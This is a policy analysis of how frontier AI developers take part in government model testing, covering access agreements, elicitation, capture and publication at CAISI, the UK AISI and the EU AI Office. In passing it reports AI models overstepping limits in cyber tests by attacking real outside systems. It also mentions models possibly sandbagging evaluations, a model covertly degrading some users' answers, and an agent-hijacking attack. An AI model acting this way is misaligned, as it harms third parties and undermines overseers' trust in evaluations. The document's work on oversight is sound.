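# Industry seats in government AI evaluation bodies, and the evidence from technical standards committees

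## Who tests AI models for governments, and where developers sit

Several governments run technical units that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These state evaluation bodies rely on the companies that train the models, known as frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers supply the models, hold much of the knowledge that testing requires, and sometimes contribute people or money. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also plan an industry-funded body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would set the tests.

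People disagree about whether this participation improves or weakens the testing, and much depends on the kind of role a company holds. A seat, in the broad sense, is any standing role that lets a company shape an evaluation body's work, such as a vote on a board, a place on a drafting committee, membership of a consortium, staff on loan, or funding.

### What a frontier evaluation measures

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as techniques that test AI systems across tasks to understand their behaviour and capabilities relevant to risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

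To test, for example, whether a model can help an unskilled person attack a computer network, testers could build a practice network with known weaknesses and recruit people who have no security training. Half would get the model and the other half only a search engine. The testers would then count how many people in each group break in and record how far they get. The difference between the groups is the model's contribution. In a cheaper version without participants, testers give the model hacking tools and record how many steps of the attack it completes alone.

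A low score on a capability test can mislead. If the model refuses to help, testers learn something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its ability, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. If the model tries and fails, the fault may lie in a clumsy prompt or a missing tool. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or extra training. This is called elicitation, and a low score after little of it is weak evidence of safety.

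When done well, such tests produce figures that a government can act on. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that, in tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

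Developers run evaluations of this kind themselves, but governments have reasons to run their own. A company about to sell a model gains from finding it safe. A government can also put rival companies' models through the same test and draw on secret knowledge of real attacks that no company can fully match. It also needs warning of new forms of attack, because hospitals and utilities must prepare for them no matter who releases the model that makes them possible.

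*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, while AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the government. The road safety agency can also buy a car from a dealer, whereas an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, and a tester without legal powers has to ask for it.

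### Three state evaluation bodies

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI here refers to the body under all three names. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot block a release or compel a company to submit a model. The Commerce Department has also made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, so the same office examines companies' products and manages the government's working relations with them.

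The UK AISI is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, and for most of its existence it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, has since issued the institute's main announcements, including *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Like CAISI, the UK AISI began without regulatory powers, and ministers were still making requests of developers in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan urged companies: "if you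 cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act. It opened in 2024 and is part of the European Commission. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict its sale. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Araujo and colleagues therefore treat the office as a regulator that also does much of the same work as the institutes.

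A developer that dislikes how CAISI or the UK AISI treats it can legally stop cooperating, and both bodies know it. The EU AI Office depends less on a developer's goodwill, but it still needs the company's engineers to explain how the model works.

### From tested company to voting member

A developer is in its weakest position when it is a tested company under contract. In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-deployment testing (tests before a model's public release), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such a contract gives the company no formal say over the evaluator's wider work, but the company still has some influence because it can negotiate the terms on which the evaluator sees its model.

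Consortium members have a broader role. The largest consortium is the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name, widened the aims to include innovation and adoption, and asked existing members to sign an amended agreement. NIST's member list, updated in October 2026, has about 190 entries. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the former xAI), as well as universities, banks, law firms, a farm machinery maker, independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute.

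Members work in six task groups. One looks for gaps in evaluation methods, another shares approaches to measuring chemical and biological risks, and a third drafts standards for testing. Any organisation with relevant expertise, data or models may apply, and NIST chooses whom to admit. Two rules in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit the benefits of membership for developers. NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so a member can influence testing methods but cannot use the consortium to influence the evaluation of its own model. Members must also use fixed wording when they describe their participation in public, and must send opinion articles about it to NIST for clearance before publication.

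Lending staff brings a company closer to the work. The nearest documented case is again the consortium, whose members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement. Under this standard American contract, a company may contribute people, equipment or money to joint research with a federal laboratory, while the laboratory may contribute anything except money. NIST requires each organisation to name every employee who takes part, even informally or briefly. These employees work on shared methods but stay on their employers' payrolls. A full secondment, in which a developer's engineer joins a government test team and takes instructions from it, would be a much stronger seat, but documented examples at the three state evaluation bodies are hard to find.

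Funding is more delicate, since a body that needs a company's money has a reason to avoid offending it. In a mild example, the UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund for research into keeping AI systems under human control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's own testers. A developer that paid for the testing itself would have far more influence, and SAFA's planned industry funding raises that possibility.

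Drafters of standards help write the rules by which others will test. Members of the NIST consortium do this by helping to prepare "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards organisations. The consortium does not control the final text, but many of the same companies also sit on the committees that receive the drafts. Whoever writes the first version of a standard has also already decided a lot, including which questions it addresses.

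The strongest seat is a vote on a governing board, and Singapore is the clearest example. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops open-source tools for testing AI, is wholly owned by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. Large companies can join as premier members, and each appoints one voting representative to the governing committee. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine current premier members, which are Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce and IMDA itself.

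Companies therefore hold eight of the nine votes, and two of those eight belong to one corporate group because IBM owns Red Hat. The AI Verify Foundation's charter requires two-thirds of the representatives for a quorum and a majority for a decision, so six representatives can meet and four can decide, even if the government's representative is absent or opposed. The committee advises on strategy and sets the direction of the foundation's product plans. Its proceedings are confidential unless it chooses otherwise.

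These rights give industry less control than they might suggest, because premier members hold them only by contract. They are not members of the foundation in company law, and IMDA remains the owner. The foundation's tools mostly help businesses check finished applications for faults such as invented facts, bias and leaks of private data. It is not a state evaluation body in the sense of a unit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Singapore gave that role to a separate organisation, the Digital Trust Centre. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a premier member of the foundation.

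None of the three main state evaluation bodies (CAISI, the UK AISI and the EU AI Office) gives frontier developers a vote. The first two make decisions as parts of their national governments, and the third does so as part of the European Commission. Most of the argument about industry seats is therefore about influence without a vote, which is harder to see and measure.

### Consultation and capture

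Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, through pressure, dependence or shared outlook. All three could arise in AI testing. A developer might threaten to stop cooperating. An evaluator might have no other source of models to study. Officials who trained in the same laboratories as the developers' staff might share their views about which risks are serious.

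Ordinary consultation can look like capture from outside, because officials ask companies for advice and often follow it. In consultation, though, the officials also hear from others, make the decision themselves and can reject the companies' advice without putting their own work at risk. Frequent meetings therefore do not prove capture, and neither does a decision that pleases industry, since the industry's advice may have been right. If a developer tells testers that their cyber test is faulty and they change it, an outsider can seldom tell whether they fixed a mistake or gave in to the developer. Better evidence of capture is a pattern of decisions that favour the industry at the public's expense, together with a plausible account of how the industry brought them about.

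The concern about state evaluation bodies is real, but so far it is mostly about what might happen. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. By late 2026 some critics of CAISI had a more specific worry, reported by ABC News, that closer White House supervision could lead to altered or muted findings in deference to the technology industry. A company could exert that kind of influence through politicians, without a seat in the evaluation body.

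A separate objection applies even without regulatory capture. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that relying heavily on industry for technical standards creates a "democratic deficit", because many apparently technical choices are really choices about values. One example is how much risk of misuse to tolerate in exchange for a more useful model. Company engineers could be entirely honest and still have no public mandate to decide this. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the objection does not come only from the industry's opponents. The same article describes the opposite problem, a "technical deficit", in which legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. This is largely why governments go to industry for help.

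### Why standards committees are the nearest comparison

A standards committee is a group of experts, mostly company employees, that drafts and votes on technical standards. In the network attack example, a committee might require every such test to include a comparison group without the model, and require testers to make a stated minimum effort at elicitation and report failed attempts. A testing body would then run the test on a particular model and report the results. A lenient rule can do more damage than a lenient measurement of one model, because it can distort every measurement that follows it.

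Despite this difference, committees are the closest well-studied comparison. As in AI evaluation, companies know the product best and can afford to send experts to long meetings, while public bodies and consumer groups have fewer people to send. Committees have worked this way for decades and have often left membership lists, successive drafts and voting records, so researchers can check who took part and who got what they wanted. State evaluation bodies date only from 2023 and do much of their work in confidence.

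Standards committees differ from AI evaluation bodies in ways that weaken the comparison. A committee usually includes several rival firms, each with a reason to resist a rule that favours another, whereas a pre-deployment test may involve only one developer and one agency. Committees spend years on a text that anyone can later read, while evaluators may have only days or weeks with a model. Votes matter a great deal in committees but hardly at all in today's state evaluation bodies. Evidence about voting is therefore most relevant to bodies such as SAFA that would write tests, while evidence about expertise probably applies to today's evaluation bodies too.

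### Rigour, access and independence

These different arrangements can be compared on rigour, access and independence. Rigour is the likelihood that a test would find a dangerous ability if the model had one, which depends heavily on elicitation and the choice of tasks. Access covers which version of the model the evaluator can test, with or without safeguards, for how long, and with what information about its training. Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose its own tests, reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it without permission from the company or a politician.

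A single industry seat can improve some of these measures and worsen others. A developer's engineer who shows testers how to get the best out of a model improves their access and the rigour of the test. But if the testers come to depend on that engineer for the next model, they may be more reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

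## How evaluators get access to models

Neither CAISI nor the UK AISI can test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and the terms of that agreement largely determine what the testers can find. A company can cooperate by lending an early version for three days with every safeguard switched on, but the testers will then learn little about what the released model can do.

### The terms of an access agreement

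CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic came first, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described these partnerships as "ongoing" and based on updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda often record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties.

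The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. In practice the company starts the process. It knows when a model will be ready and decides whether to offer it for testing and in which version. The version matters because training can continue after the testers have finished. A model that can't complete a hacking test in an early version may be able to complete it in the version that customers get.

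The two sides also have to settle which safeguards stay on. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't specify the length of a test, confidentiality terms or how an agreement can be ended. The last omission may matter least, since a developer can leave by not offering its next model. CAISI can also leave, but it would then lose access to the model.

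By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Voluntary access can evidently sustain regular work. But the figure is weaker evidence about pre-release access, because it includes evaluations of models already on sale and NIST does not break it down by developer, version or level of access. CAISI has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but testing those requires no agreement because anyone can download them.

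### What each level of access can reveal

At the lowest level of access, a tester can only send queries and read the answers, as a paying customer does. The model stays on the company's computers, and the tester reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. This is enough to count how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes. But when the tester gets a refusal, they may not know whether it came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. The company can usually see every query.

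Reducing a model's safeguards lets testers measure what it would do for someone who had got past them. The clearest recent example is the UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was their standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

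Testers working with safeguards on might have recorded refusals and never seen this behaviour. But the result does not show how often customers using a product with safeguards would meet the same problem. An evaluator therefore needs both versions, one to measure the model and one to measure the safeguards.

A further level of access lets testers read the model's internal reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide these steps from customers or show only a summary. The steps may show that the model misinterpreted the task, or that it treated the task as a possible test and deliberately underperformed. The answers alone don't show whether a model was unable to do a task or did not try. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect what produced the answer.

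The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. A tester who has a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, study its internal activity and run any number of tests without the company watching. Working with a copy is also the most direct way to learn what a thief could do with a stolen one. But a tester can't learn from the weights alone how the model behaved during training or what went wrong inside the company.

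Some evaluations require company documents, such as training records, internal test results and logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much these documents can matter. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

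The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while assembling records to share with the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the January incident partly because it was preparing records for METR, and an outsider who tested only the finished model would probably never have learned of it.

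### The UK AISI's access since 2024

The UK AISI had trouble from the start getting access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test their models before release, although developers had endorsed such testing at the British government's AI safety summit five months earlier. Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

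Access became uncertain again in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had not lost access to models altogether, since it tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week.

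A wider restriction became public later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays an account from Politico's sources that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with the UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American authorities had tested Astra first.

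On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the short-lived request, and that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with Washington (carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

The UK AISI therefore again depends on each developer's consent. It has also learned that a foreign government can interrupt its access even when the institute and the developer have no dispute.

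### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that created another route to unreleased models besides CAISI's agreements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA. They only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

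Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it crosses a classified threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

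The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Because the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI would have to seek access to that model under its own agreements.

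Outsiders can check little of this. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the detailed framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Secrecy has a plausible purpose, since developers could stay just below a published threshold and adversaries could learn from it what the NSA can measure. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres,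 which take no money from developers, assess the models instead.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models, but events that summer made the scheme look less voluntary. In mid-June the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. Later that month officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. CNBC then reported that the companies' lists of early users would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the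 government does not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the result as a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported her remarks in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). If she is right, the American system gets some of its access through the threat of export controls, a tool the UK AISI does not have against American companies.

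The White House's security review covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, a summary of press reports. Anyone can test an open-weight model once its developer has published it, but by then it is too late to withdraw the model, so testing before release would matter more for these models.

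### Compulsory access in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation: checking that a provider complies with the AI Act and investigating systemic risks. Detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

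Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), cover almost every level of access described above. The Commission first adopts a decision specifying what the provider must supply, how and by when. This can include an API, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can also include everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. The provider must not impose constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission may order it to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

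Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must protect business secrets. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

On paper this is far stronger than anything CAISI has announced, but the enforcement known so far is more modest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents described above. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen,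 the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

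A legal dispute may decide how far the power reaches. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, according to the text the Future of Life Institute maintains online. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the law. Bloomberg's sources described the opposing view, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that view, the company has a duty to assess risk even if the failure occurs in a laboratory.

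If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the Commission can compel access to a model once it is on sale but may be unable to examine it during development. CAISI's voluntary agreements are most useful during development, because the developer can still change or delay the model.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copy. Each agency that holds the weights adds staff and computers through which they could leak. Query access avoids this problem because the weights never leave the company. Security concerns also explain part of the disagreement over logging. Logs help a company notice theft or misuse, but they also reveal the testers' questions, which the company could then train a model to answer well.

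Trade secrets are a further reason, because a rival could learn a great deal from a model's written reasoning or training records. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to replicate its technology. The episode suggests that developers take imitation seriously, even by ordinary customers.

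The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that a May 2026 draft of the American order allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, which is still long by the industry's standards. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so full 30-day reviews of the two would have overlapped. If several governments insisted on testing one after another, each would add to the delay.

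The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send weights to several agencies, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model's reasoning or insist that safeguards stay on. Under a confidentiality agreement, testers can read the reasoning and use a version without safeguards on the company's own computers. A developer can also reduce the delay from testing by offering the model earlier, although testers then have to test an unfinished version.

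Not all developers want to keep access voluntary. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard.

### Whether cooperation secures more than compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access usually argue that a company will show a trusted partner things it would hide from an inspector. A legal order can make a company hand over a working API and documents, but it cannot easily get an engineer to mention that the model performs much better with a different tool. A company under investigation also has reason to have its lawyers review every answer.

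CAISI's record offers some support for this. CAISI tested unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, before the June 2026 order and without any power to demand access. The UK AISI got similar access to Mythos 5. If the research exemption holds, European law might not have secured access in either case.

Voluntary access can be unreliable, however. British access failed in September 2026 because the American government objected, despite the UK AISI's good relations with developers. In Europe, the AI Office turned to its legal powers only after voluntary cooperation produced documents it found inadequate. The companies had volunteered those documents even though the powers already existed, which is some evidence against the view that compulsion drives out cooperation.

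This evidence doesn't settle the question, because Europe's powers are only four months old and the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. A fair comparison would look at what one developer gives both CAISI and the Commission for the same model. The US government also doesn't rely on goodwill alone, since it can restrict exports. For now, the claim seems right about early access and informal help, but wrong about access during a dispute. Guaranteed access would matter most in a dispute, when a company has something to lose from letting the testers in.

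### What a dependent evaluator can afford to say

The Mythos 5 case helps show how much an evaluator holds back because it needs access to a developer's next model. On 4 August 2026, the UK AISI published its report on the model's unsanctioned actions. The report embarrassed Anthropic and exposed a weakness in the institute's own testing. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

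The evidence of retaliation is poor, despite the suspicious timing. Anthropic gave a different explanation, the White House made its request to OpenAI as well, and in October Anthropic published its own detailed study of the incident. The case is better evidence that a body without legal powers can publish an unwelcome finding, at least once. The harm to independence may come later and be harder to detect, because officials who saw an awkward report followed by a missing model cannot be certain that the two were unconnected, and may write the next report more cautiously.

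Complaining about access is probably harder than complaining about a model. When reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It did not say that British testers had wanted the model and not received it. The government may have known that Washington was the obstacle, in which case criticising Anthropic would have been unfair. Either way, the public got no account of what the institute had been unable to test.

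CAISI is even harder to judge because it has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026. When an evaluator does publish, a short note on which version of the model it tested, how long it had and which safeguards were on would let readers judge how much weight to give a reassuring result. Even that note is risky for an evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill, because by disclosing that it had three days, for example, it would be criticizing the company that will decide whether to offer it the next model.

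## Who sets the tests and who may publish the results

Before anyone queries a model, officials have to choose which dangers to test for and what results would alarm them. Testers then run the model for as long as they have access, try to bring out its full ability, write up their findings and perhaps show the developer a draft. The remaining decisions are whether to publish the report and how to act on it. A developer can strengthen or weaken the evaluation at each of these steps, usually without a formal seat on the evaluation body.

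### The Kimi K3 test

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is among the better documented recent evaluations. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities, made with the UK AISI.

The testers relied on two exercises. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3's score came from partial progress. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the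 most capable models did on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The other exercise, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

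CAISI disclosed that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route deliberately built for the attacker. It also said that, because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual exercises. The model's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the scores of other models.

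The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. CAISI did not say what Moonshot supplied or whether Moonshot saw a draft. The testers may have needed less help from Moonshot, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Choosing the risks and the threshold

Both exercises tested hacking, so a low score would not have shown that Kimi K3 was safe in other respects. The White House framework for testing models before release also covers only hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A developer that helps choose which risks to test could steer testers towards the ones its model handles well. It could also warn them about a danger they had missed, because its engineers see the model misbehave in training long before any official does.

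A developer with a say over the threshold for concern can change an evaluation's verdict without changing the test. CAISI's main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". CAISI also concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. Kimi K3 would have crossed a threshold of one completed attack in ten attempts. It would have fallen far short if officials had required success in more than half of the attempts, a threshold that the two best closed models, with six and seven successes, would have crossed.

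Comparing a model with the frontier can also mislead about how dangerous it is, because the model can fall further behind every month as the frontier advances and still be just as useful to a criminal.

Developers can also influence test methods through public comments. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. OpenAI and its critics can both comment, and anyone can later compare the final version with the draft.

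### How effort changes a result

The time that a developer allows limits how many attempts testers can make, and the number of attempts can greatly change the score. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each task in a set on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 5 per cent of them. With ten independent attempts, the chance that it fails a task every time is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so it will solve about 40 per cent of the tasks at least once. With 50 attempts, the same model will solve about 92 per cent.

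Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. A model might solve the easiest 5 per cent of tasks every time and never solve the rest, and then ten attempts would give the same score as one. Most models fall somewhere between that case and full independence, so testers need to run the repeated attempts and can't calculate the result from a single one.

The same arithmetic applies to Kimi K3's single success. If its true success rate on the simulated network is 10 per cent, a team with time for only three attempts would have had a 73 per cent chance (0.9^3) of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model couldn't complete the attack. Even ten attempts leave a lot of doubt, because one success in ten gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

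Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a browser can fail a hundred times unnoticed, but an intruder in a bank's network may set off an alarm with the first failure. So a developer that objects to a best-of-ten score may be right that it misrepresents real attacks, or may just want a more flattering number. Testers can address both possibilities by also publishing the single-attempt score.

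Attempts also have to be long enough. In the network exercise, CAISI and the UK AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A developer would make an unreleased model look weaker by supplying it with a much lower limit. But a developer can also help by recommending the prompts and tools that work best with its model.

In the Kimi K3 comparison, American developers' cooperation probably made their own models look more dangerous. With safeguards on, those models might have refused many of the tests and scored worse than Kimi K3, and readers could have wrongly concluded that the Chinese model was better at hacking.

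Developers can distort the results of a public benchmark without any contact with the testers. They can train a model on the benchmark's tasks, by accident or on purpose, or train it to refuse those tasks while leaving its wider abilities intact. Private tests make both harder, so evaluators have good reason to keep some tasks secret even from companies they work with closely.

### A flaw that cooperation fixed

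In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser and other software on a person's behalf, and helped CAISI's staff understand how it worked. CAISI later tested the released product and found two new security flaws. OpenAI wrote that September that its engineers at first believed other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker.

CAISI showed that they were wrong by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

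The UK AISI was examining OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse at around the same time. OpenAI gave the institute internal design information and let it test with some protections turned off. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

These cases are good evidence that cooperation can make a product safer, and that government testers can find problems a company's own engineers have dismissed. It is hard to judge from them how often this happens, because OpenAI reported both cases itself, and a company has little reason to publicise a flaw it has not fixed.

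They were also easy cases, because the flaws were repairable and OpenAI, once it knew about them, wanted them fixed as much as the testers did. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would put the company and the evaluator on opposite sides, and they might cooperate less.

### Drafts, and the results that reach the public

A developer that reads a draft report can point out a badly configured test or a detail that would help attackers. It can also ask for softer wording. Outsiders can tell which kind of change was made only if the evaluator discloses it, and evaluators don't always disclose changes, even those made after publication. CAISI's page on Kimi K3 shows an update date of 12 August but doesn't explain what changed, so the update could have corrected a score or a typo.

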